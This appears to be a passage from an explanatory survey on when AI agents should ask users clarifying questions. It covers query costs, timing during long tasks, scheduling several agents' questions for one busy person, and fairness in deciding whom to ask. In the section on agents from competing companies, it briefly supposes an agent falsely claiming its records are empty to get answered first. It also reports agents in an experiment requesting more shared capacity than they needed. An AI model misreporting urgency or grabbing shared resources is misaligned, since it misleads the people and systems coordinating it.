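This proof does not hold when value is measured in points. Suppose a direct flight scores 10 if the user must arrive before noon and their employer will pay the higher fare, and 0 otherwise. The standard flight always scores 6. Each condition has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the other. After one "yes", the direct flight has an expected score of only 5, so the assistant would still book the standard one, and asking either question alone adds nothing. But if the assistant asks about the arrival time first, and then about the fare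 if the user must arrive before noon, its expected score rises from 6 to 7. If each question lowers the score by 0.4, the assistant asks 1.5 questions on average and still gains 0.4 points overall. The agents that Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built look only one question ahead, so they could miss this gain.

Information gain can favour useless questions, as can the gate that Zhang and colleagues tried. If the only seats left are in the back row, asking whether the user prefers the front or the back could provide a full bit of information but no points. It is also unclear how to express a person's effort in bits. In their main test of the stopping rule, Bıyık and colleagues adjusted the cost on 100 simulated users so that the robot would stop when its learning levelled off, which means the resulting number is not an estimate of how much a question burdens anyone.

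A robot may also be sure of something false, and then it has no reason to ask about it. For example, someone shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. They keep the mug well away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people, and the robot may draw the wrong conclusion about people. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot sorts the task's features into those the person taught consistently, those they left unclear, and those that are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the consistent features and discards what it learned about the unclear ones. Most of its uncertainty is then about the unclear features, so it asks about them when it chooses questions by information gain.

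Across 20 simulated set-ups, this improved the robot's performance by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard approach. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one set-up. However, if the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for an unclear one, it discards what it correctly learned and starts out worse.

The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about. In a study with 12 people, this improved the robot's learning, made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload. Starting from the sorted features also improved learning, but Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct sorting in this study. Participants' rankings showed no clear preference for explanations, and one person was unsure how much weight to give the named feature. In simulations with one unclear feature, explanations helped at first, but performance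 later declined. If someone considers only the robot's distance from people, the robot can't learn from their answers how much that distance matters compared with its distance from the laptop.

### When to ask during a long task

An agent has fewer options as a task progresses. Once the airline stops allowing seat changes, the user's answer can't help with that booking, however unsure the assistant is. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses value during longer tasks. They used 84 sets of instructions that each lacked some necessary information, and supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps it normally needed with full instructions. The table gives some of the results from more than 6,000 runs, as the percentage of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

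| What was missing | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, in short tool-use tasks | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| The data source, in short tool-use tasks | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| The goal, in code repair | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |

In the tool-use tasks, an agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. By 70%, the information no longer helped. Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but in their code-repair results, learning the goal at 90% still raised the success rate from 46% to 71%. The samples were small, and the first row's timed results come from only 18 combinations of task and model. It seems sensible for agents to ask about the goal early, but a late question may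 still be worthwhile.

These agents received the information without having to ask for it, so the experiment measured only the benefit of an answer. An early question may also be less of a burden, since the user has just typed the request and is probably still at the screen. But an agent that has barely started may ask about something it would soon have found for itself.

Gulati and colleagues also observed when three older models chose to ask questions during simulated office work, with 100 sessions for each model. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

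### Where the rule can go wrong

The developer usually chooses the query cost, and this choice can determine whether the system asks anything at all. In Dong and colleagues' results, the best simple policy was to ask until 90% confident at a cost of 0.01, and to ask nothing at 0.20. For their factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead used limits on how many words a user is willing to read and write. Messages within the limits carry no penalty, however badly they interrupt the user. Users could set the query cost themselves, but most would have little idea what number to enter. A developer that wanted more preference data for training would have a reason to set the cost low.

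Dong and colleagues also assign the same cost to every question, which they describe as a first approximation. Suppose an assistant has ten questions about a trip, each worth 1.2 points, and the developer has set the cost at 1, so every question passes the test. If the real cost starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 with each question as the user gets tired, the ten questions together are worth 12 points but cost 14.5. The user would have been better off if the assistant had stopped after two.

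A rising cost would solve this problem within one conversation, but an agent can still ask too many questions for other reasons. It usually compares several candidate questions and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Some estimates will be too high by chance, and the agent is more likely to pick those questions. The more candidates it compares, the more likely a poor question is to seem worth asking. The same person may also be answering questions from other agents, each of which counts only its own questions.

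Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure about the aisle when it should be 70% sure, and the user can't correct a mistake. It values a perfect answer at 0.5 points, so it won't ask when asking takes 1 point away from the user. The answer is really worth 3 points, so the user loses 2 points on average. If the two percentages are swapped, the assistant asks an unnecessary question and the user loses only 0.5 points. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes are more serious.

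### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) advised models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example of what can go wrong was a user who asks an assistant to clean up their desktop and loses all their files.

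OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, revised on October 29, 2026, says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover every reading. It should check with the user if it expects they might not endorse the request on reflection.

Several of the new examples are about when a model may assume something instead of asking. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may use a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. Guessing is better than asking when users can easily notice and correct mistakes, and these two requirements make that easier.

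Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes other cases. A model writing a marketing plan should remember the names of the user's restaurants rather than ask again. If a user has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and then asks for a chocolate cake, the model should ask once and place the order if they confirm. If they instead want cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking. Before it books a business trip to London, the model should propose limits, such as a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. Asking about these limits early could replace many later questions.

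OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the new guidance, CNA reports in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Almost anyone would agree that cupcakes for a school class are not an impulse purchase, so that example is little help to an assistant that is 70% sure its user wants an aisle seat.

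## Sharing one person's attention among several agents

The calculations so far involve one agent and one user. If the user is overseeing several agents, a question from one also makes the others wait while the user answers it. A question that would be worth asking if there were only one agent can still do harm by delaying an answer that a more urgent task needs.

More than 10% of people who use Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and office work, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly do this. Agents' requests for clarification were among the signals the developers missed most consistently, and they sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer. At Anthropic, Claude spends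 about 80% of interactive session time waiting for human input, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, though some of that is waiting for new instructions. One engineer there compared supervising agents to minding several children who all want equal attention, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026).

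Long and colleagues built a dashboard that helps developers plan parallel work and flags agents that need an answer. In short coding tasks, 16 developers worked 63% faster with it, although they felt no more in control. Such a dashboard doesn't determine which questions the agents should ask.

### Search, ask or work

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) address that problem in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* In their main example, a manager has several agents, each handling one purchase. An agent finds that it doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. The answer may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it. The agent also has work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as calculating what each supplier would charge. It finishes the purchase once it has done this work and has the missing information.

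The model divides time into periods, and a central controller makes the decisions for all the agents. Each period has four steps:

1. The controller chooses which questions to send to the manager.
2. The manager is available with a fixed probability *a*. If available, the manager answers at most one waiting question, which need not be the oldest.
3. Each agent searches the records, does one unit of its other work, or waits. It can't search and work in the same period.
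4. The results arrive. If a search has succeeded, the agent withdraws its question.

The controller's objective is to minimise the expected total of four costs: *w* for each period in which a task is unfinished, *c* for each search, κ for each notification, and η for each answer. Urgent tasks have a higher *w*. The last two costs together make up the query cost. If an agent withdraws a question before the manager reaches it, the manager has been interrupted but has not had the effort of answering.

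Searching becomes less promising with each failure. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is in the records, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)^*k* / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*].

If *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, then on average 60 of 100 such tasks have an answer on file, and the first search finds 30 of them, a 30% chance of success. Of the 70 tasks still unsolved, 30 have an answer on file, and the second search finds 15 of those, a 21% chance. The third search finds 7.5 of the remaining 55, a 14% chance, and a fourth would have an 8% chance.

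An agent that has asked and has no other work should keep searching while the manager is away, as long as

*q*(*k*)(η + *w*/*a*) > *c*.

The term in brackets is what a successful search saves, which is the effort of an answer plus an average wait of 1/*a* periods. If *w* and η are both 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, a success saves 3. After three failures, another search is worth about 0.24, which is more than *c*, so the agent should continue. It should stop after five failures. With these numbers, the agent should first ask at once if the notification cost κ is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if κ is 3, and after three if κ is 8.

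### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can do worse by putting off its question, even when it has other work to do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is on file, one search shows whether it is, and the manager is available half the time. The penalty is 0.1 for a search and 1 each for a period of delay, a notification and an answer.

If the agent has no other work, searching first has an expected cost of 3.1, compared with 3.3 for asking first, so it should search. If it has one unit of work left, searching first has an expected cost of 3.6, compared with 3.55 for asking first, so it should ask. A search takes up a period the agent could have spent working, whereas the manager can answer while the agent works. The chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

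A small change would alter this result. If the penalty for a notification were 1.2 instead of 1, the busy agent should search first too. But the effect is common when agents can search repeatedly. In at least 88% of the single-agent settings that Wang and colleagues examined, adding one unit of work raised the number of answers the best plan required.

The busy agent's plan only works if it can withdraw its question. If the manager is away, the agent searches, and half the time it no longer needs an answer. Some interfaces make an agent stop searching once it has asked. Asking first would then cost 4 and searching first 3.6, so the agent would do better to search first. Allowing withdrawal therefore lowers the total cost slightly but makes the manager answer more often. With repeated searches, withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting, and in 19–40% of settings it also increased the number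 of answers. A company that judged its agents by how few questions they asked would discourage this. However, the gain is real only if the company has fairly valued the manager's time.

### Why the best order depends on every waiting question

Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on each task separately always gives the best order for the manager to answer questions. For example, scoring each question by its urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere, then answering the highest first, is simple but not always optimal.

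Suppose one person has agents arranging a flight, a hotel and a gift. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for the flight, 1 for the hotel and 0.5 for the gift. The flight agent has a 75% chance of finding its answer on file, the hotel agent has a 10% chance, and only the person knows the answer about the gift. One search is enough to show whether an answer is on file. Searches and questions carry very small penalties, and the person can answer one question every period.

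With only the flight and the hotel, the person should answer the flight question first. The hotel will probably have to wait, but this adds little to the total cost, which is 6.10, compared with 6.14 in the other order. When the gift is added, it is better to answer the hotel question first, while the flight agent searches. That search will probably succeed and leave the person free for the gift, whereas answering the flight question first would probably leave two agents waiting. The total cost is 7.36 with the hotel first and 7.65 with the flight first.

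Such reversals are rare. Among 3,942 randomly generated sets of three tasks, adding the third task changed which of the other two should come first in 2% of sets and changed the best decision in only 0.8%, so a reasonable score would usually be good enough.

### The Pairwise Coordination Policy

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of tasks, so a controller can find the best one exactly only for a few tasks. The Pairwise Coordination Policy that Wang and colleagues propose builds an estimate from smaller problems. For each task *i*, it calculates *V*ᵢ, the lowest expected cost if that task had the person to itself. For each pair, it calculates *V*ᵢⱼ, the lowest expected cost if the two tasks shared the person. The cost of sharing is

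Δᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢⱼ − *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ.

Suppose two agents can do nothing but wait for answers from a person who is available half the time. Each period of delay costs 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The person should answer the more urgent question first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, at a cost of 1 each, so Δ is 2. The policy estimates the cost of finishing all the tasks by adding up all the *V*ᵢ and Δᵢⱼ. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated remaining cost.

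This policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. If searches can no longer succeed and every answer must come from the person, the policy's result is within a factor of two of the best possible result. There is no such general guarantee while searches can still succeed. Wang and colleagues give a condition for checking individual cases, but checking it takes about as much computation as finding the best plan.

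Considering questions only in pairs can hide a bottleneck. Suppose there are 12 identical tasks, each with nine units of other work, and a person who can answer one question per period. Any two questions can wait until late without causing a delay, but all 12 can't. Because the policy checks only pairs, it treats postponing them as harmless. A version that postponed questions whenever two plans looked equally good had a cost of 163, when the minimum was 114. The recommended version has the person answer a question in such cases, which is optimal here.

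### How much coordination saves

Wang and colleagues compared policies on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, where they could calculate the lowest possible cost.

| Policy | Average excess over the lowest possible cost | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method without the costs of sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
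| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

On average, the pairwise policy cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than searching once, and 31% less than asking in random order. Most of that advantage comes from choosing sensibly whether to search, work or ask on each task. The second policy in the table also does this but ignores congestion, and the pairwise policy cost only 1.1% less on average. Someone with three or four agents would therefore usually gain little from accounting for congestion, though the average saving grew to 12.1% in larger simulations with 48 tasks. These figures don't measure the harm done by agents that act independently, because even the second policy had one controller choosing which questions to send.

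Where congestion did matter, agents following the policy that ignored it asked the person too often and searched too little. The policy accounted only for a search's benefit to the agent making it, but a successful search also leaves the person free to answer the other agents.

In a further test, language model agents carried out procurement tasks in groups of four. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver within a limit it hadn't been told. A search returned six documents, including outdated versions, drafts and requirements for other purchases. If the search succeeded, the documents also included the real limit. A script played the manager. The agents, all running GPT-6.1-Sol, made no mistakes in 640 supplier choices, so differences in cost came only from how the policies coordinated the agents.

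When searches had a high cost, the pairwise policy did exactly as well as always asking if the manager was always available. If the manager was available a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy's average cost was 11.2% lower than that of the policy that ignored congestion. The policy that ignored congestion never searched, because a 24% chance of success didn't justify a search cost of 1.5 for any one agent. The pairwise policy made 3.6 searches per group and asked three questions instead of four. Each setting had only ten groups and the savings varied widely, but the model predicts a similar saving of 9.4%.

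### What the model leaves out

The controller needs estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how likely the person is to be available. Wrong estimates usually did little damage in the synthetic cases. When the controller's estimate of the person's availability was 0.2 too low, the excess averaged 0.74% but reached 10.3% in the worst case, and the policy that ignored congestion did better on average.

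The model also assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that an agent never acts on a guess. As the seat example showed, guessing and letting the user correct mistakes is often better than asking. Real people tend to answer several questions in a row, but the manager in the model answers one per period and is no more likely to be available just after answering. The model also leaves out fatigue.

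### Agents from competing companies

The assumption of a single cooperative controller is the hardest to meet when a person's agents come from different companies. In the earlier example of two waiting tasks, delay costs 4 per period for one and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. Suppose the less urgent agent could be sure to find its answer with one search costing 1.5. Searching would cost its company 2.5, including one period of delay. Asking costs the company only 2, for the average wait of two periods, because the company doesn't bear the user's effort. The agent therefore asks, which saves its company 0.5. If its question arrives first and the user answers in order of arrival, the urgent task waits an average of two extra periods, at a cost of 8.

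Economists have studied this problem in ordinary queues. *A Characterization of Optimal Queueing Regimes* (2024) explains that people join too often because they consider their own wait but not the longer wait they cause for those who come later. Limiting the queue's length or charging people to join can correct this. Naor (1969) first made the case for a charge in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*. In advertising, companies competing for consumers' limited attention similarly send too many messages overall, according to *Competition for attention in the Information (overload) Age* (2012).

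The interruption budgets described earlier apply to one task at a time, so ten agents with a budget of three questions each could still ask 30. A user-level limit would cover all of a person's agents, whoever made them. It would protect the user's time, but it wouldn't ensure that the best questions were asked. If the limit were first come, first served, each agent would have a reason to ask before searching for the answer itself, and an urgent question might arrive after the limit had been reached.

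Dividing the limit equally among the agents would stop the race, but some might then use their whole share even if they didn't need it. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), four agents requested computing capacity from a shared pool, with a cap of 30 units each. When they could see the cap, some agents that needed less asked for up to 30. Relying on agents to hold back is no safer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents instructed to respect a shared resource quickly lose out to agents that don't respect it.

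Charging for each question would discourage the questions that matter least. In the example above, a charge of just over 0.5 per question would make the less urgent agent search instead. Companies could also bid to have their questions answered first. *Decentralized regulation of a queue* (1995) proves that bidding for priority can produce both the right number of arrivals and the right order of service, if all customers' service times follow the same exponential distribution. But a company would bid based on what the answer is worth to the company, so a shopping agent that earns a commission might outbid one that is trying to arrange a medical appointment.

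It is also unclear who would set the price. *Audited Auctions* (2026) argues that putting a direct price on the harm advertising does to others is impractical, partly because users may lack the information or attention to influence what they see. Having to price every agent's questions would itself take up a user's attention. If the price were too high, agents would guess instead of asking, and the user would suffer most of the harm from wrong guesses.

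The user's own assistant could collect the questions from every company and choose among them, as the controller does in the model. It would then depend on the companies to report honestly how urgent each task is and whether the answer might be on file. In the trip example, the flight agent has to wait because it will probably find the answer itself. If it falsely claimed that its records were empty, the assistant would put the flight question first.

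## Dividing the questions among different people

An agent can avoid asking its user a question by relying on what it has learned from other people. This works well for users with common tastes, but the agent will often guess wrong about the preferences of users with unusual ones. The developer also has to decide which people will answer the questions the agent learns from.

### When to ask and when to guess

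Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model the choice between asking and guessing. Each user has *n* yes-or-no preferences, and users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes. In a city, for example, one group might want museums and historical sites, and the other restaurants and cafes. Nobody fits their group perfectly. Each of a user's preferences differs from the group's with probability *p*, which is the noise rate. The agent knows the sizes of the groups and the noise rate, but not which group a user belongs to. It asks about *k* of the preferences and guesses the rest, and the user's utility is

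*n* − *k* − *B*,

where *B* is the number of wrong guesses. Answering a question therefore takes away as much as a correct guess adds.

Suppose there are ten preferences, the noise rate is 0.1 and the groups are equally large. An agent that asks nothing gets half its guesses right, for an expected utility of 5. If it asks one question, it can assume that the user belongs to the group that usually gives that answer. A later guess is right if the answer and the guessed preference both fit the user's group, or if neither does. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so nine such guesses give an expected utility of 7.38. A second question would lower this to 6.56. If the second answer points to the same group as the first, the agent's guesses stay the same, and if it points to the other group, the agent is back to an even chance.

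Now suppose 90% of users belong to one group. An agent that asks nothing and always guesses the majority's tastes is right 82% of the time, for an expected utility of 8.2. Asking one question lowers this to 7.38, because the answer can't improve the other guesses. An answer that matches the majority's taste confirms what the agent already assumed. After any other answer, the user is equally likely to belong to either group, since 9% of all users are majority members with an unusual taste on that point and another 9% are minority members with their group's usual taste. An agent that maximises average utility therefore asks nobody, which gives majority users 9 on average and minority users 1.

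If the agent asked one question anyway and always followed the answer, users in both groups would expect 7.38. Each majority user would lose 1.62 and each minority user would gain 6.38. The average falls only because the majority is nine times as large. Not asking saves most people a little effort but leaves a few with a plan that hardly suits them.

Letting users correct mistakes often works better than asking about a seat, but it doesn't remove the inequality. On average, a majority user would have one mistake to correct, and a minority user would have nine.

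### Giving more weight to the worst-off

A developer who objects to this result can give more weight to users who do badly. Park and colleagues use a standard formula from economics, which averages

*U*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

over all users, where *U* is a user's utility and γ is the aversion to inequality. When γ = 0, only the average matters. When γ = 2, raising a user from 1 to 2 counts three times as much as raising a user from 2 to 3. As γ grows without limit, only the worst outcome matters.

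Moderate aversion to inequality leads to more questions. With 25 preferences, equal groups and a noise rate of 0.1, one question gives the highest average utility, but the best number is four when γ = 2 and six when γ = 5. After one question, the agent assigns one user in ten to the wrong group and then gets nearly all their other preferences wrong. After three questions, this happens to fewer than 3% of users. The extra questions burden everyone slightly but spare a few people a very bad result.

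When γ reaches 10, the best number of questions falls to two, and at higher values it falls to zero. The worst-off user is then someone for whom every guess is wrong, and that person's utility is zero however many questions the agent asks. Asking more questions leaves fewer guesses, which makes it more likely that all of them are wrong. In the earlier example of a user with ten preferences, if the agent asks nothing and guesses five preferences typical of each group, all ten guesses are wrong for about six users in a million. If it asks nine questions, its one remaining guess is wrong for about one user in ten, who has answered nine questions and still has a utility of zero. Asking all ten questions would treat everyone equally, but only because everyone's utility would be zero.

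This reversal depends on questions being so burdensome. Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten types of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. They subtracted only 0.3 of a correct guess for each question, so a user who answered all ten still got a utility of 7. Four questions gave the highest average utility. The best number rose to nine when γ = 5 and to all ten when γ = 10.

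The case for asking everything also depends on how the system guesses. It filled in the most likely preferences given each user's answers, which isn't meant to protect the worst-off. Since everyone in the data likes exactly two types, a system that guessed "no" ten times would make two mistakes for each person, and everyone would get 8 without answering any questions. Those guesses wouldn't help anyone choose what to eat, but they show that a developer who wants to protect the worst-off has to consider how the system guesses as well as how many questions it asks.

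In this model, every user finds a question equally burdensome, and the answers benefit only the person who gives them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the burden differs from person to person. These differences matter when answers also help other people, because the developer can then choose whom to ask.

### Who should try the uncertain option

*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies a closely related problem, in which groups of people learn from each other's experience and somebody has to try the uncertain options. Its simplest example has two groups and three options. Suppose, for instance, an assistant books hotels for budget travellers and business travellers, who use it equally often. Both groups could stay at a new hotel, which is worth 0.4 on average, but nobody knows this yet. The budget travellers' usual hotel is worth 0.5 and the business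 travellers' usual hotel is worth 0.8.

A budget traveller therefore loses 0.1 by staying at the new hotel, and a business traveller loses 0.4. To minimise the total loss, the assistant should send only budget travellers there. Business travellers then learn that the new hotel is worse than their own without staying in it.

Budget travellers don't benefit from the arrangement. Suppose the quality of a stay has a variance of 1. A group that learns alone, and whose usual hotel is better by Δ, has to try the new one about (2/Δ²) ln *T* times over a long run of *T* bookings. It loses Δ each time, so its total loss is about (2/Δ) ln *T*. That is 20 ln *T* for budget travellers and 5 ln *T* for business travellers. Budget travellers lose more in total because two hotels of similar quality are hard to tell apart. When the groups share what they learn, budget travellers still make all 200 ln *T*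 trials and lose 20 ln *T*, as they would alone, while business travellers lose almost nothing.

Baek and Farias prove that this happens generally. In their basic model, any method that minimises the total long-run loss leaves one group no better off than if it had learned alone, and it is the group whose best available option is worst. (The proof assumes that no other group ties for last place.)

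This can happen without anyone intending it. A common bandit method called UCB gives each option an optimistic estimate, which rises slowly while nobody tries the option and falls when somebody does. UCB picks the available option with the highest estimate. Whenever the new hotel's estimate rises above 0.5, UCB sends the next budget traveller there and the estimate falls again. The estimate almost never reaches 0.8, so UCB almost never sends business travellers there.

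### The Nash bargaining solution

As an alternative, Baek and Farias use a theory that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It treats the groups as if they were negotiating over how to share the benefits of cooperation. Each group's gain is the difference between what it would lose alone and what it loses under the agreement. Nash set out four conditions for a reasonable agreement:

1. No other agreement would make one group better off without making another worse off.
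2. If the groups are in identical positions, they gain equally.
3. Changing the units in which one group's gains are measured doesn't change the agreement.
4. Removing options that the groups would not have chosen doesn't change the agreement.

Only the agreement that maximises the product of the groups' gains satisfies all four conditions. If any group gains nothing, the product is zero, which rules out the arrangement that minimises the total loss. The third condition is useful when the burden is attention, because a developer has no reliable way to compare one person's effort with another's.

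In the hotel example, let *s* be the share of the trials that business travellers make. Without the factor ln *T*, budget travellers gain 20*s* and business travellers gain 5 − 80*s*. The product of these gains is largest when *s* = 1/32, which gives budget travellers 0.625 and business travellers 2.5.

*Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) proposes a different goal, minimising the largest loss that any group bears. The table applies each goal to the hotels.

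| Arrangement | Loss to budget travellers | Loss to business travellers | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Lowest total loss | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 19.4 | 2.5 | 21.9 |
| Smallest largest loss | 16 | 16 | 32 |

Equalising the losses would leave business travellers much worse off than if they had learned alone, so they would have good reason to leave. But the Nash solution may not seem fair either. Budget travellers still make 97% of the trials, and their loss falls by only 3%. The solution divides the gains from cooperating, measured from how each group would have done alone. Budget travellers would have done badly alone, so the solution will not satisfy someone who thinks that starting point is unfair.

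The fourth condition is also open to dispute. Baek and Farias note that replacing it with one that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 leads to a different solution.

### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the share of the total gain that the groups give up by choosing the Nash solution. In the hotel example, the total gain falls from 5 to 3.125, a loss of 37.5%.

Baek and Farias prove that with *G* groups, the Nash solution keeps at least *r*(2√*G* − 1)/*G* of the largest possible total gain. Each group's maximum gain is the most it could gain without making any other group worse off than it would be alone, and *r* is the smallest of these maximums divided by the largest. Four groups with equal maximums would keep at least 75%. The guarantee is much weaker when the maximums are unequal, but the actual loss is often smaller than the guarantee allows. When they gave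 groups access to options at random, the median loss was 7.3% of the largest possible total gain with three groups and 1.5% with 50. In a deliberately lopsided arrangement, it rose from 33% to 52%.

They also tested the idea on data from 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can vary tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can be dangerous. A system had to learn from each patient's characteristics whether a low, medium or high dose was best. Baek and Farias compared three racial groups. The group that benefited least from shared learning gained 7.6 units under the solution with the lowest total loss and 24.6 under the Nash solution. The gain of the group that benefited most fell from 69.2 to 49.4, but the total gain fell by only 0.8%.

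When they divided patients by age instead, the total gain fell by about 6%. Patients under 70 gained 15.4 instead of 13.1, while older patients gained 48.7 instead of 54.9. Compared with the previous division, the group that gained less improved by a much smaller amount, and the total gain fell by more. These are long-run calculations from a model fitted to past records, so we don't know how the groups would fare in a real trial of limited length.

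### Free riding

Business travellers in the hotel example are free riders, because they benefit from other people's exploration without exploring themselves. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, calculate how large this advantage can be. The total regret of someone who learns alone grows with the logarithm of time. A free rider who watches that person use a standard learning method can keep their own total regret below a fixed limit, however long they both continue.

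If everyone has the same tastes, the free rider doesn't need to know how the other person's choices turned out. A diner can go to the restaurant that an experienced local visits most often, because the local will have stopped going to the bad ones.

This can fail when tastes differ. The local may love loud restaurants that the diner would hate. Jung and colleagues prove that the free rider may then need to know both what the other person is like and how much they enjoyed each place. If either is missing, the free rider's regret can grow as it would for someone learning alone.

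The same is probably true of answers to an agent's questions. To use one person's answers to help someone with different tastes, an assistant has to keep those answers along with some information about the person who gave them. Sharing answers widely can therefore reduce the number of questions but leave the people who answer with less privacy.

Free riding isn't always a problem. Using one person's answer to help a thousand others takes nothing more from the person who gave it, and making all thousand answer the same question would be a waste. It becomes unfair when the same people always answer the questions, or when early users do it for everyone who arrives later.

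### Choosing respondents by cost and reliability

People also differ in how useful their answers are. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, built a system that decides when to ask a question and whom to ask. They call the respondents teachers. Each has a query cost and a reliability β, and prefers the better of two items with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*)),

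where *d* is the difference in value between the items. A teacher with β = 0 answers at random. At each step the system either asks a teacher or acts on what it has learned so far, and it plans several steps ahead.

The most reliable teacher isn't always the best one to ask. In one example, a system recommends AI conferences to a student by asking professors which types of paper are most relevant. Benchmark papers have a relevance of 5. The student should read papers from ICLR if application papers have a relevance of 8, and from ICML if it is 6. A very reliable professor would prefer application papers in both cases, so the answer wouldn't show which conference to recommend. A less reliable professor, with β = 1, would prefer them 95% of the time in the first case and 73% of the time in the second. After enough answers, the system could tell how large the difference in relevance was from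 how often the professor made mistakes.

In simulations, the system earned more when it could choose a professor than when it got one at random. This isn't surprising, because two of the three professors answered almost at random. It also did better than simpler methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. But those methods relied on a professor with β = 0.01, who was right barely more than half the time, so they were rather easy to beat.

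How reliable a person's answers are can also depend on the subject. The method in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) therefore chooses each question together with the person who answers it, for a fixed total number of answers. It could send medical questions to one person and programming questions to another.

Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers share the same values and differ only in how accurately they report them. If this is true, it makes sense to ask whoever gives the most information for the least cost. If teachers' values differ, the choice of teacher also determines whose preferences the system learns. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of reliability could lead a system to ask some groups too rarely and miss important perspectives, and that differences in cost could reflect existing inequalities. They suggest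 checking the estimates for bias and setting fairness limits on who gets asked.

In Freedman and colleagues' simulated vaccine trial, the "teachers" were medical tests. The cheapest was a ten-minute survey of symptoms, which they priced at $1.20, based on the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. By the same method, ten minutes from someone who earns $58 an hour would cost eight times as much, so a system that measured query costs by wages would ask poorly paid people first.

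### Comparing rules for dividing questions

None of these models covers how to divide questions fairly among users, so the example below applies their ideas with invented numbers. Suppose a developer needs 60 answers to improve a travel assistant for a group of students and a group of nurses. Each question is a burden of 1 point for a student and 3 points for a nurse, who usually gets it after a long shift. The improved assistant will be worth 100 points to the students as a group and 200 to the nurses. For now, suppose answers from either group are equally useful.

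| Rule | Questions to students | Questions to nurses | Burden on students | Burden on nurses | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whoever has the lowest query cost | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Equal numbers of questions | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Equal burdens | 45 | 15 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Burdens in proportion to benefit | 36 | 24 | 36 | 72 | 108 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 47 | 13 | 47 | 39 | 86 |
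| Random selection, on average | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 120 |

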